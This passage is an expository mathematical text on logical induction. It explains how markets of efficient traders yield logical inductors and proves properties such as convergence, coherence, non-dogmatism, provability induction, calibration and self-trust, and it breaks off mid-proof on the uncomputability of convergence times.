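If an efficient trader exploited LIA's prices, then by the dominance result TradingFirm would exploit them too, and its net worth would have no upper bound. But MarketMaker keeps TradingFirm's net worth below $1 in every world, so no efficient trader exploits the prices. The prices are also computable, because a program can carry out each step. LIA is therefore a logical inductor.

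The proof works even if TradingFirm is inefficient, because MarketMaker limits the profits of inefficient traders too. Over time, TradingFirm has to run more traders, with polynomial time limits of increasing degree, and the number of truth assignments Budgeter has to check can grow exponentially with the number of sentences.

The proof also works for any order of the traders. A different order generally leads to different prices, but they still form a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues note that LIA has no definite running time until someone fixes this order and the order in which MarketMaker tries rational prices.

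### Whether every logical inductor is a market of traders

LIA shows that a market containing all efficient traders can produce a logical inductor. *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues the converse, that for any logical inductor there is a market with the same prices that contains every efficient trader. The post compares this to decision theory, where it is useful to know that maximising expected utility has certain attractive properties, but better to know that every method with those properties amounts to maximising expected utility.

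The argument begins with a sequence of prices P and a single trader T. In the kind of market the post describes, all orders must add up to zero, so every share bought has a seller. Let B be the budgeted version of T, and let M be a second trader that always does the opposite of B. Their orders add up to zero at the prices P.

Without a limit on M's losses, this would work for any prices. M loses whatever B gains. If T exploits P, then B also gains without limit when its budget is large enough, so M eventually runs out of money. If T does not exploit P, either B stops after finitely many trades, or Budgeter never interferes and B is the same as T. B's gains have an upper limit in both cases, so M can trade against it forever with a large enough finite budget.

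To include every efficient trader, the post replaces B with the sum of all the budgeted traders. In LIA, MarketMaker keeps their total gains below $1. The logical induction criterion alone does not bound the total for other logical inductors, because it gives each trader its own upper limit, and infinitely many such limits can have an infinite sum, even with weights of 2^(−k−b). The post argues that the total is bounded because no single trader exploits P, and that this extends to infinitely many traders if their total budget is finite, but a finite total budget limits only their losses.

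Choosing the weights based on P fixes the argument. If trader k with budget b never gains more than G dollars against P, its weight can be 2^(−k−b)/(1 + G). The combined gains then stay below $1, and M needs only a small budget. Such weights exist for every logical inductor, though there may be no program that computes them.

Even with this repair, the result does not show how a market would arrive at the prices P. M cancels the other traders' orders at any prices where it can afford to, so many prices other than P would also balance the market.

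A comment on the post points out that LIA's market has no trader on the other side of TradingFirm's trades. If TradingFirm buys a share at $1, the market maker sells it. The comment suggests adding a trader that does the opposite of TradingFirm. Since TradingFirm's net worth always lies between −$2 and $1, the added trader would never lose more than $1 or gain more than $2.

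## Where the probability of a single sentence ends up

In a logical inductor, the price of each sentence converges to a limit, and these limits obey the laws of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues prove each fact from the criterion alone by describing a trader that would exploit the market if that fact were false.

### Convergence

Suppose the price of φ never settles. Then for some price p and margin ε, φ costs less than p − ε on infinitely many days and more than p + ε on infinitely many others. A trader can buy a share whenever the price is low and sell it when the price is high, gaining at least 2ε each time whether or not φ is true.

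The trader has to limit its holdings. Suppose it buys one share every day the price is low and sells all its shares the next time the price is high. The price stays at 35 cents for 1 day, then for 10 days, then 100, then 1,000, with a single day at 65 cents after each spell. The first three spells earn the trader 30 cents on each of 111 shares, or $33.30. In the fourth it spends $350, so by the end of that spell it is down $316.70 in any world where φ is false. If φ is undecidable, such worlds always remain plausible, and each longer spell brings a larger loss. The trader's net worth therefore has no lower bound, and the trader does not exploit the market even though it profits on every share it sells.

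A trader that never holds more than one share avoids the problem. Its orders must also be continuous. Let h be its holding after yesterday's trade. Let b be 1 at prices up to p − ε, falling steadily to 0 at p − ε/2, and let s be 0 at prices up to p + ε/2, rising steadily to 1 at p + ε. The trader buys b(1 − h) shares and sells s·h, which leaves it with

(1 − b − s)h + b.

The trader's holding is always between 0 and 1 share. The trader pays at most p − ε/2 per share and receives at least p + ε/2, so it gains at least ε on each share it sells. Its unsold holding cost less than $1, so after it sells S shares, its net worth is at least εS − 1 in every world. If the price keeps swinging, S grows without limit and the trader exploits the market. The trader is also efficient, because the formula for its holding grows by only a fixed amount each day.

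So the price of φ converges to a limiting price P_∞(φ), though the proof does not say how soon.

### The limiting prices are coherent

A *completion* of a theory assigns true or false to every sentence of the language without contradicting the theory. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many completions, because it leaves infinitely many sentences undecided. Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that prices define a probability distribution over the completions of a theory Γ if they meet three conditions:

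1. If Γ proves φ, the price of φ is 1.
2. If Γ proves "not φ", the price of φ is 0.
3. If Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true, the price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their prices.

For the first condition, suppose Γ proves φ but the limiting price of φ is 90 cents. From some day N on, φ follows from the output of the deductive process by propositional logic, and its price stays below 95 cents. A trader that buys one share every day from day N gains at least 5 cents a day in every plausible world. It needs no cap on its holdings, because no plausible world makes its shares worthless. N is a constant in the trader's program, and the proof works even if nobody knows its value. For the second condition, a similar trader sells a share of φ every day.

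For the third, suppose φ and ψ each settle at 30 cents and "φ or ψ" settles at 50. Once the deductive process has ruled out that both are true, a trader can buy a share of "φ or ψ" each day, sell one share each of φ and ψ, and keep the difference of about 10 cents. If φ or ψ is true, the dollar the trader receives covers the dollar it owes. If neither is true, it receives and owes nothing. If "φ or ψ" cost more than the other two together, the trader would make the opposite trades.

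The three conditions let us choose a completion at random by deciding all the sentences in order. The first sentence φ_1 is set to true with probability P_∞(φ_1). If it is true, φ_2 is set to true with probability P_∞(φ_1 and φ_2)/P_∞(φ_1), and so on. The third condition makes the probabilities of true and false add up to 1 at each step, and the first two prevent any choice that contradicts Γ. The probability that a sentence φ is true in the resulting completion is then P_∞(φ).

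A logical inductor therefore becomes logically omniscient in the limit. Its probability for "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" converges to 0 or 1, and no sentence has a higher limiting probability than any sentence it implies.

### How coherence depends on the rules for paying out

The trader for the third condition must be able to buy shares of "φ or ψ", and they must pay exactly when φ or ψ is true. Garrabrant and colleagues allow bets on every Boolean combination of sentences, and they define plausible worlds so that these shares pay correctly. An earlier version of the theory instead let traders exchange a share of φ and a share of "not φ" for a dollar. If these shares cost 50 and 45 cents, a trader can buy a fifth of each for a total of 19 cents and exchange them for 20. Such trades push the sum of the two prices towards $1.

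The laws that prices obey depend on the logic that determines which shares pay out. Intuitionistic logic, for example, does not accept "φ or not φ" as a general law. Under its rules, neither φ nor "not φ" may ever pay, so someone who buys both for 95 cents can lose all of it, and the two prices need not add up to $1. Sam Eisenstat has formulated an unpublished version of logical induction based on this logic, in which conditioning on "φ or not φ" recovers the classical probabilities.

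More generally, it is safe to exchange a share of one sentence for a share of another when the first sentence implies the second. Someone who owns a share of "rain and cloud" should always accept a share of "rain" for it, because the second pays whenever the first does. A market that guarantees a different set of exchanges would have a different logic. The coherence theorem shows that if shares pay out by the classical rules, the prices come to follow those rules too, so it is not an independent argument for classical logic or probability.

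### Coherence in the limit is easy to achieve

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) describes a much simpler coherent distribution. The construction starts with the theorems of Peano arithmetic and goes through all sentences in a fixed order. It adds each sentence unless its negation follows from what is already there, in which case it adds the negation. This produces a single completion, whose sentences receive probability 1 while all others receive 0.

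No program can do this exactly, because no program can always determine that a negation does not follow. But a program can approximate it by accepting, on day n, every sentence that no proof of at most n characters has refuted. Once its decisions on the earlier sentences have settled, its decision on the next one changes at most once more, so every probability converges. Before then, the probabilities can be absurd. If "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 3" comes early in the order, the program assigns it probability 1 until a proof refutes it.

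Abram Demski proposed a less arbitrary method in 2012. It draws sentences at random, favouring short ones, and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept. The probability of φ is the chance that φ belongs to the resulting theory. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of posts on the problem, describes Demski's probabilities as coherent and computably approximable, and presents a variant that draws programs instead of sentences. Demski's method therefore shares coherence in the limit with logical inductors. Garrabrant and colleagues see the main advantage of logical inductors in how they treat sentences before the deductive process reaches them.

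Mercier and colleagues are sceptical of any probability that a program can only approach in this way. However long the program runs, we cannot tell from its output how close that output is to the limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. They conclude that such a probability is as useless to finite beings as one that arithmetic cannot define at all. This objection applies equally to the limiting prices of a logical inductor.

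### Sentences that the theory cannot decide

The single completion gives every undecidable sentence a probability of 0 or 1, which the logical induction criterion rules out. If Γ does not refute φ, then P_∞(φ) > 0, and if Γ does not prove φ, then P_∞(φ) < 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property *non-dogmatism*.

The proof uses a trader that buys one share of an undecidable sentence φ at 50 cents, another at 25, another at 12.5 and so on. If the price of φ fell towards 0, the trader could make all these purchases and exploit the market. The proof that the price cannot approach 1 is the same, except that the trader buys "not φ". Non-dogmatism concerns only the limit, so a price of 0 on some early day does not violate it.

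The same strategy works for infinite sets of axioms, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If each axiom had a probability of one half, independently of the others, the probability that all were true would be zero. To prevent this, a trader can buy a share of "the first m axioms are all true" for some m where the share costs less than 50 cents, then a share for a larger m at less than 25 cents, and so on. If the axioms are consistent, a world in which every share pays remains plausible. So the limiting prices of these ever longer conjunctions stay above some fixed positive number. This holds for any consistent list of sentences that a program can generate.

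### Complexity and the lowest possible price

How close to 0 the limiting price can be depends on how hard the sentence is to describe. Fix a universal computer on which no program is the beginning of another, and let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs φ. For every logical inductor there is a constant C > 0 such that, if Γ does not refute φ,

P_∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(φ)).

Likewise, if Γ does not prove φ, its limiting price is at most 1 − C · 2^(−κ(φ)).

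A single trader is enough to prove the lower bound. It runs every program for longer and longer. When a program of length ℓ outputs a sentence, the trader places an order for 2^k shares of it at a price of at most 2^(−2k−ℓ), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Filling one such order costs at most 2^(−k−ℓ), so all the orders for this program cost at most 2^(−ℓ). Because no program is the beginning of another, the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over all programs is at most 1, and the trader never spends more than $1. If no constant C worked, then for every k there would be some sentence, not refuted by Γ, cheap enough for the trader to obtain 2^k shares. Its net worth would be at least 2^k − 1 in a plausible world, and since k can be any number, the trader would exploit the market. (To keep its orders continuous, it fills each one gradually as the price falls further, which only changes C.)

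In notes on assigning probabilities to logical sentences, Jeremy Hahn asks for a minimum probability of 2^(−ℓ) for any sentence of length ℓ that coherence does not force to 0. Using complexity instead of length can give a far higher minimum. For example, the conjunction of the first million axioms of ZFC is enormously long, but a short program can print it. However, the theorem gives no value for C, and therefore no numerical minimum for any particular sentence.

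### Comparison with the universal semimeasure

Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s also gives more weight to simple descriptions. Its *universal semimeasure* M assigns each string of bits the probability that a universal computer, given random coin tosses as its program, produces output beginning with that string. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of a string's two continuations can add up to less than the probability of the string itself, which is why M is called a semimeasure. M predicts as well as any computable method, apart from a bounded amount of error, but no program can compute M.

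To use a logical inductor for the same task, we can add to the language new symbols b_1, b_2, b_3, …, which do not appear in Γ, and let b_i mean that the i-th bit is 1. The string 011 then corresponds to the sentence "not b_1, and b_2, and b_3". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a constant C > 0 such that the limiting price of every string is more than C times the probability M gives it. If C were 1/1,000, the limiting price of the true sequence would always be more than a thousandth of the probability M gives it, however long the sequence. The limiting prices can therefore also be used to predict observations.

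The reverse does not hold. The bits can stand for the truth values of arithmetical sentences, listed in order. By the result about infinite sets of axioms, the limiting prices then give positive probability to the set of sequences that form a completion of Peano arithmetic. M gives this set probability zero. A program can approximate M from below, so if M gave the set positive probability, a program with access to coin tosses could generate a completion with positive probability, which is impossible. This argument does not apply to a logical inductor, because its prices can fall as well as rise on the way to their limits. The fact that M gives completions probability zero also explains why conditioning M on more axioms of arithmetic each day is no substitute for logical induction. The probability of all the axioms so far shrinks to zero, and the conditional probabilities may then not be well-behaved.

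### Certainty about universal statements

A drawback of non-dogmatism is that a logical inductor can become certain, in the limit, of every instance of a general statement but not of the statement itself. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then for each number n it can prove that none of its proofs with n or fewer symbols leads to a contradiction, so the limiting price of each of these statements is 1. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it cannot prove the general statement "Peano arithmetic is consistent", so the limiting price of that statement is below 1.

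*Gaifman inductivity* requires a reasoner's probability for a true universal statement to approach 1 as the reasoner sees more and more of its instances, if a program can check each instance. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), by Marcus Hutter and colleagues, states a more general condition, under which the probability of "for all x, φ(x)" is the limit of the probabilities of conjunctions of more and more of its instances.

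Will Sawin and Abram Demski found an obstacle at a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), they proved that if a method of assigning probabilities becomes certain of true universal statements and has some plausible coherence properties, its limiting probabilities for some short true statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that …" must be arbitrarily low.

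A sentence about its own price shows how this can happen. Let ρ state that for every number k there is a day after day k on which ρ costs less than 1/k dollars. Suppose ρ is false. Then for some k, the price of ρ is at least 1/k on every day after day k. This is a true universal statement that a program can check day by day, so a Gaifman-inductive reasoner becomes certain of it. Since it implies "not ρ", coherence requires the price of ρ to approach 0. This contradicts the price staying at or above 1/k. So ρ is true. If its price converges, the limit is therefore 0, and the reasoner becomes certain that a true sentence is false.

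Non-dogmatism rules this out, so no logical inductor can be Gaifman inductive. Dropping non-dogmatism would not make Gaifman inductivity possible, because computability and full coherence in the limit together rule it out.

In a related result, Mercier and colleagues prove that a coherent distribution over Peano arithmetic that satisfies the more general condition must give probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. If a statement of the form "there is an x such that …" is true, and a program can check each case, then the statement is provable and has probability 1. If such a statement is false, every instance has probability 0, and by the condition so does the whole statement. Negation extends the result to statements of the form "for all x", and the same reasoning applies each time another quantifier is added. Arithmetic can define the limit of any computable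 sequence of prices, but Alfred Tarski proved that it cannot define its own truth, so no computable procedure can converge to these probabilities.

The condition amounts to assuming that the numerals 0, 1, 2, … name every number. Peano arithmetic also has models with extra, nonstandard numbers, and in some of these models, one of the extra numbers encodes a "proof" of a contradiction. Checking ordinary numbers can never rule those models out. A logical inductor's remaining doubt about consistency is the probability it gives to completions of Peano arithmetic that describe them.

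### Using the limiting prices from the start

Suppose someone could publish the limiting prices on day 1 and never change them. Every theorem would cost $1 from the beginning, and no price would conflict with any other. No program can compute these prices, so by definition they are not a logical inductor. They also fail the logical induction criterion, because an efficient trader can exploit them.

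Take the symbols b_1, b_2, b_3, … again. There are 2^m strings of m bits, and exactly one of them is correct, so their prices add up to $1 and at least one costs no more than 2^(−m). The trader goes through all strings in order of length, one a day. On day n, it sells whatever it bought the day before and buys

n / max(1, n·p)

shares of the new string, where p is the string's price. This is $1 worth of shares, or n shares if those cost less than $1. Because prices never change, the trader always gets back exactly what it paid, so it is never down by more than $1. The cheapest ten-bit string costs at most 1/1,024 of a dollar and comes up on day 1,023 or later, so the trader buys at least 1,023 shares of it. In a world where that string is correct, they are worth at least $1,023. Longer strings bring larger gains, and since the definition of exploitation counts gains in any plausible world,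 the trader exploits the market. (Peano arithmetic has enough undecidable sentences for a similar construction without new symbols.)

This strategy is not safe against an actual logical inductor, because the price can fall between the purchase and the sale, and such losses can add up without limit. So whether a market meets the criterion depends on both how its prices move and where they end up.

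The trader's success hardly seems a fault in the limiting prices, since the trader only ever recovers its money. It counts as successful because each day it briefly holds an unlikely bet that would pay a very large amount in some world. One response is to narrow the definition of exploitation so that gains count only if they are unlimited in a set of worlds with positive probability. This change would still not exclude the trader. The limiting prices dominate the universal semimeasure, so they give positive probability to the set of sequences that look like fair coin tosses. As the initial segment of such a sequence gets longer, its price falls towards 0, so the trader's largest gains in that world have no upper limit.

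A second proposal would require the trader's net worth to grow towards infinity in some world, instead of peaking and falling back. The trader above would not meet this requirement, since it is down by about a dollar on most days. But another trader could choose a chain of longer and longer strings, each costing at most half as much as the one before, and keep one share of each. Its total spending would be bounded, and its net worth would keep growing in the world that matches the whole chain. Continuity makes it harder to choose the strings, but at constant prices the trader can sell a bad choice without loss. This argument is only a sketch, but it suggests that no fixed prices would satisfy the second proposal either.

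One also cannot simply ignore gains that occur in only some worlds, because the proofs of non-dogmatism and the complexity bound rely on them. An unpublished result, mostly due to Eisenstat, suggests that the choice of definition may matter less than it seems. It concerns a weaker criterion that does allow constant prices. Possibly under further technical assumptions, any method that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one for every deductive process. The two criteria would then differ only for prices tailored to particular deductive processes, such as the limiting prices of a single theory.

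## What is learned about sentences before they are proved

A method can have the right limiting price for every theorem and still be useless before the theorems are proved. For example, it could price each theorem at $0 until the deductive process outputs it, and at $1 from then on. Logical inductors do better, but no guarantee can cover a single sentence on a single day, because changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days always produces another logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove theorems about infinite sequences of sentences φ_1, φ_2, …, and judge the market on day n by its price for φ_n. A single program must be able to write out each φ_n in time polynomial in n, but proving φ_n may take arbitrarily long.

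### Provability induction

*Provability induction* is the theorem that if the theory proves every φ_n in such a sequence, the price P_n(φ_n) tends to 1 as n grows. If the theory refutes every φ_n, the price tends to 0.

Suppose a slow program prg outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove that it always does. Let φ_n be the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2". Each φ_n is short and can be proved by running the program on input n. If the deductive process outputs φ_n only on day 2^n, then φ_100 does not appear until around day 10^30. The logical inductor's price for φ_n on day n still tends to 1 as n grows.

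If the price of φ_n on day n did not approach 1 as n grows, then for some ε > 0 it would be below 1 − ε on infinitely many days. A trader could buy a share of φ_n on one such day, wait for the deductive process to output φ_n, and then do the same on the next such day. It would gain at least ε each time and never have more than $1 at risk, so it would exploit the market.

The trader must also be efficient, and running the deductive process up to the current day may take too long, so it runs the process for a limited number of steps each day and treats a sentence as undecided until it finds the proof. It may find a proof late, but it always finds it eventually. As in the proof of convergence, it buys fractions of a share to keep its orders continuous, and its undecided holdings never exceed one share in total. The trader still exploits the market even though, with the delays above, a share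 bought on day 10 pays out on day 1,024 and a share bought on day 1,024 pays out on day 2^1,024.

Provability induction also applies to statements about consistency. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, and let φ_n be the sentence "no proof of a contradiction from Peano arithmetic has f(n) or fewer symbols". This sentence is short because it refers to f(n) without writing the number out. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, each φ_n is a theorem, so its price on day n tends to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that this alone is unimpressive, since a program that classified every theory as consistent until it found a contradiction would do as well. But given a sequence of inconsistent theories, that program would be wrong about each one until it found the contradiction. A logical inductor's price on day n for "the nth theory is inconsistent" tends to 1, however long the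 shortest proof of a contradiction is.

### The meaning of "timely"

Garrabrant and colleagues say that a logical inductor assigns probabilities p_n to the sentences φ_n *in a timely manner* if for every ε > 0 there is a day N such that

|P_n(φ_n) − p_n| < ε for every n > N.

"Timely" means that, for every n above some threshold N, the nth sentence has a good price on day n. No theorem gives a value for N, and N can differ between sequences.

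Comparing day n with sentence n is an arbitrary choice, and the result does not depend on that exact pairing. If a program can write out φ_n in polynomial time, it can do the same for the 2n-th or n²-th sentence. Provability induction then applies to those sequences too, so the price of the n²-th sentence on day n also tends to 1.

If the limiting prices of the φ_n approach probabilities p_n that an efficient program can compute, then the price of φ_n also stays close to p_n from day n onwards, and the largest gap between them tends to 0 as n grows. A related result applies even when the limiting prices are hard to compute. Suppose that each φ_n reaches a price of at least 10 cents on some day from day n onwards, perhaps much later. Then its price on day n is below 9 cents for only finitely many n, because otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying on those days and selling when the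 price reached 10 cents.

### Truths that look random

When some sentences in a sequence are true and others false, the best available price may be the frequency of truth. Let φ_n state that the digit of π at position Ack(n, n) is a 7, where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could write out Ack(4, 4) in full. If these digits are unpredictable, a sensible price is 10 cents. (The nth digit would not work as an example. A program can calculate it in time polynomial in n, so the price on day n tends to 0 or 1, according to the truth.)

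To define "unpredictable", Garrabrant and colleagues use weightings. A *weighting* gives each day n a number w_n between 0 and 1, and these numbers must add up to infinity. An efficient program must be able to write out a continuous formula for w_n in terms of the prices through day n. Let t_n be 1 if φ_n is provable and 0 if it is refutable. The sequence is *pseudorandom* with frequency p if, for every weighting,

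(w_1·t_1 + … + w_n·t_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n)

tends to p. In other words, no efficient method of selecting sentences finds a group that is true more or less often than the rest. The theorem is that *if the theory decides every φ_n and the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p, then P_n(φ_n) tends to p.*

Suppose instead that the price of these digit sentences falls below 7 cents on infinitely many days. A trader buys only at prices below 8 cents and, as before, limits its undecided holdings to one share. The amounts it buys are a weighting, so by the definition of pseudorandomness about 10% of its shares pay out in the long run. So it gains at least 2 cents per share on average and exploits the market. Provability induction is the special case p = 1, since every selection from a list of theorems contains only truths.

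Nobody has proved that the digits of π meet this condition. It also depends on the market, because the weightings may use its prices.

The condition excludes some sequences that have an obvious best price. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and every sentence in block k states that the digit of π at position Ack(k, k) is even. If the first five blocks are false and the sixth is true, the frequency of truth jumps from 0 to 90%. If the seventh is false, it falls to 9%. The frequency may never settle, even though 50 cents is a sensible price for every sentence until someone knows the digit.

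A stronger version of the theorem covers this case. It requires the frequencies to converge only for weightings whose total weight between day n and some later day f(n) stays below a constant, for every n. If f(n) is late enough, such a weighting puts only limited weight on any block, however many sentences it contains. This weaker condition is enough because the trader that enforces the theorem never needs more than one undecided share.

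### The Benford test

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier algorithm that learns frequencies without traders. The test uses the numbers 3↑3 = 27, 3↑↑3 = 3^27 (about 7.6 trillion), 3↑↑↑3, which is a tower of 7.6 trillion 3s, and so on. These are all powers of 3, and the first digits of the powers of 3 follow Benford's law, so a fraction log₁₀ 2 of them, or about 30.1%, begin with a 1. An algorithm passes the test if its probability for "the first digit of 3↑…↑3 (with n arrows) is a 1" tends to log₁₀ 2 as n grows.

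A program could pass by having that number built in. The generalised test therefore requires the right limit for every *irreducible pattern*, which is a set of decidable sentences that resembles a series of tosses of a biased coin. A program of k bits may select sentences from the set, if it decides quickly enough whether to include each one. Among the first m that it selects, the fraction of truths must be within

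c · k · √(log log m) / √m

of p, for a constant c that is the same for all programs and all m ≥ 3. Real coin tosses almost surely satisfy this for some c.

To assign a probability to sentence number N, the algorithm searches all programs shorter than log N bits, of which there are at most about N. Each program defines a class of sentences, and the algorithm keeps those whose class contains sentence N. For a pair of classes X and Y, it goes through the sentences that belong to both until it reaches one that it can't decide in time. Let Q be the number of sentences it has decided and F the fraction that are true. For each candidate probability P, the pair has the score

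max(K(X), |F − P| · √Q / (K(Y) · √(log log Q))),

where K is a program's length in bits. A high score means that X is complicated or that P is far from the observed frequency. For each Y, the algorithm finds the X with the lowest score, and it outputs the P for which the highest of these lowest scores is as small as possible.

Suppose sentence N belongs to an irreducible pattern Z with frequency p. If P is close to p, choosing X = Z keeps the score below a fixed bound for every Y, because the frequency is near p in every selection from Z. If P is far from p, choosing Y = Z makes the score grow large for every simple X as evidence accumulates. So the output tends to p.

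This earlier algorithm and LIA both use a list of programs, but the earlier one measures frequencies directly, whereas LIA lets traders profit from prices that differ from those frequencies. The earlier algorithm also gives each sentence a single probability and never revises it. To imitate revision, Garrabrant and colleagues looked at its probabilities for ψ, "not not ψ", "not not not not ψ" and so on. These tend to 1 if ψ is provable and to 0 if ψ is refutable, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not show that they converge if ψ is undecidable. They asked whether any algorithm could pass the generalised test and also converge to coherent probabilities. Logical inductors both learn frequencies and have coherent limits, though the frequency result uses a different definition of apparent randomness. In the earlier work, an irreducible pattern has to withstand selection by programs that run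 within a fixed time limit and cannot consult a market's prices.

### Calibration and bias

In a calibrated market, about 80% of the sentences priced near 80 cents are true. Suppose the theory decides every φ_n and the price P_n(φ_n) lies between a and b on infinitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the fraction of sentences priced in this range that are true converges, its limit is between a and b. If the fraction doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to some fixed value between a and b infinitely often. Sentences priced near the ends of the range count only in part, to keep the selection continuous.

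Calibration can be faked by pricing some obvious truths at 80 cents to compensate for overpriced falsehoods. A more demanding theorem, *recurring unbiasedness*, is that for every weighting, the average error

(w_1·(P_1(φ_1) − t_1) + … + w_n·(P_n(φ_n) − t_n)) / (w_1 + … + w_n)

has 0 as a limit point. If it converges, it therefore converges to 0.

To see why, suppose 0 is not a limit point. The average's steps shrink as the weights add up, so it cannot keep jumping across 0 and must eventually stay above some ε or below −ε. If it stays below −ε, the prices are too low. A trader can then buy sentences in proportion to their weights over a run of days long enough to outweigh everything before it, scaling its orders so that the whole run costs at most $1. Once the deductive process has decided all these sentences, the trader has gained at least ε/2 and can start another run.

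This strategy fails in the example with blocks of sentences. At a constant price of 50 cents, the average error can swing between about −40 and +40 cents, and a run of purchases that covers a block of false sentences loses money. The average error passes through 0 on each swing, so it has 0 as a limit point but doesn't converge.

With timely feedback, the average error does converge to 0. The weighting must select only days from a list f(1), f(2), f(3), … that are far enough apart for a program to work out whether one day's sentence is true before the market has to price the next. The program must do this in time proportional to the number of the next day on the list. A trader then knows how all its earlier bets turned out and can stake a fixed fraction of its current wealth.

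For example, suppose that the average price is 10 cents below the frequency of truth on infinitely many days, but too high on others. The trader starts with $1 and buys 0.05 shares for every dollar it has. It can never lose more than its first dollar. If the average price is 10 cents too low after 4,000 bets, the trader has at least e^10 dollars, or about $22,000, whatever the order of its gains and losses. It has more on later days with the same gap, so it exploits the market. The trader needs feedback to know its current wealth. If its stakes had a fixed size instead, its losses between good periods could grow without limit.

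### Sentences that exclude each other

Provability induction implies that the price of "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" tends to 1 for the program prg, but it does not determine the price of "prg(n) = 0" alone. For each n, exactly one of the sentences "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2" is true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if an efficient program can write out k sentences for each n, and the theory proves that exactly one of them is true, then the sum of their prices on day n tends to 1.

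If the three prices add up to $1.06, a trader sells one share of each. Until the deductive process rules out worlds in which all three sentences are true, the trader may appear to owe $3, a loss of $1.94. After that, it owes exactly $1 and has gained 6 cents, whichever sentence is true. If the prices add up to less than $1, it buys one share of each.

The same holds for any linear relationship between sentences that an efficient program can write out, as long as the coefficients stay bounded. If exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, the seven prices on day n eventually add up to about 3. If "helper(n) outputs an error" always implies "prg(n) = 0", the price of the second sentence is eventually at least about as high as the price of the first. Coherence in the limit is weaker, because it allows a market to price two incompatible sentences at $1 each until one of them is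 refuted.

### Prices for sentences about prices

A logical inductor also learns its own prices. Let ψ_n be the sentence that P_n(φ_n) is between 60 and 70 cents. The *introspection* theorem is that the day-n price of ψ_n approaches 1 over the days when P_n(φ_n) is inside this range and 0 over the days when it is outside, except when P_n(φ_n) is within a margin of either end. The margin can shrink towards 0 as n grows. A trader can buy or sell ψ_n based on the price of φ_n, but it needs the margin to keep its orders continuous in the prices.

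The paradoxical sentence χ, which states that its own price is below 50 cents, generalizes to any fixed threshold p between 0 and 1. Let χ_n state that its own price on day n is below p. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P_n(χ_n) tends to p. If the price differed from p by more than some ε on infinitely many days, even a continuous trader could profit by buying χ_n when its price was too low and selling when it was too high.

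With p = 0.8, the price comes so close to 80 cents that efficient traders cannot exploit which side it is on. By recurring unbiasedness, 0.8 is a limit point of the frequency with which the sentences are true. Each sentence is true exactly when its price is below 80 cents, so there are arbitrarily late days by which the price has been just below 80 cents about 80% of the time and at or above it the other 20%.

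### Trust in later prices

A reasoner who expects to raise a probability tomorrow should arguably raise it today. To express this, Garrabrant and colleagues define the expected value on day n of an unknown quantity X between 0 and 1 as the average price of the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", …, "X > (n − 1)/n". A portfolio with 1/n of a share in each sentence pays X dollars, to within 1/n, so its price is a natural estimate of X.

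Let f(n) be a day later than n. The theorem is that the difference between the price of φ_n on day n and the expected value, on day n, of its price on day f(n) approaches zero as n grows. Suppose a share of φ_n costs 40 cents and the portfolio for its later price costs 50. A trader buys the share, sells the portfolio and keeps 10 cents. On day f(n) it sells the share, and the proceeds cover what it owes on the portfolio. The trader has to recognise day f(n) when it comes, so the theorem requires that f(n) be computable in time polynomial in f(n).

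The *self-trust* theorem concerns what a logical inductor believes about a sentence on the assumption that the sentence's later price will be high. Let I_n be 0 if the price of φ_n on a later day f(n) is at most p, and let it rise steadily to 1 as that price rises from p to p + δ. Let Y_n equal I_n if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false. By the theorem, the expected value of Y_n on day n is at least p times the expected value of I_n, apart from an error that tends to 0. Roughly, today's probability of φ_n, given that its later price will be above p, is at least p. For example, a sentence may have a price of 20 cents today, but its probability today, given that its price will later be above 95 cents, is at least about 95%.

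If the theorem failed, a trader could profit by buying a portfolio that pays Y_n and selling p portfolios that each pay I_n. On day f(n) it would sell I_n shares of φ_n. It sells only if the price is above p, so the proceeds cover the p·I_n dollars it owes, and the portfolio it bought covers the shares. Because the trader sells I_n shares, I_n has to be a continuous function of the prices on day f(n).

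A sharp cut-off would also make the theorem false. Let φ_n state that the price of φ_n on day f(n) will be below 50 cents. If the later price is at least 50 cents, φ_n is false, so its probability on that assumption should be 0, but the theorem would require at least 0.5. The gradual version avoids this. Take p = 0.49 and δ = 0.01, and suppose the later price will be within a thousandth of a cent of 50 cents. Then I_n is at least 0.999 whether or not the price is below 50 cents, so it gives almost no information about φ_n, whose probability stays near 0.5, as the theorem requires.

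## Why the time to convergence cannot be computed

In a logical inductor, the price of every theorem tends to $1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can take an arbitrary sentence and a margin ε and compute a deadline, meaning a day after which the price stays within ε of $1 if the sentence is provable. This holds for every logical inductor over a theory that, like Peano arithmetic, can represent computable functions.

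### Two searches

Let f be a function that gives a day f(φ, ε) for every sentence φ and every positive rational ε. Suppose that P_n(φ) > 1 − ε for every n > f(φ, ε) whenever the theory Γ proves φ. The proposition is that *f is not computable*. f must also give a day for sentences that Γ does not prove, but it can be any day.

Suppose a program could compute f. A second program could then find out whether Γ proves φ by alternating between two searches:

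1. The first search goes through all possible proofs. If it finds a proof of φ, the program answers "provable".
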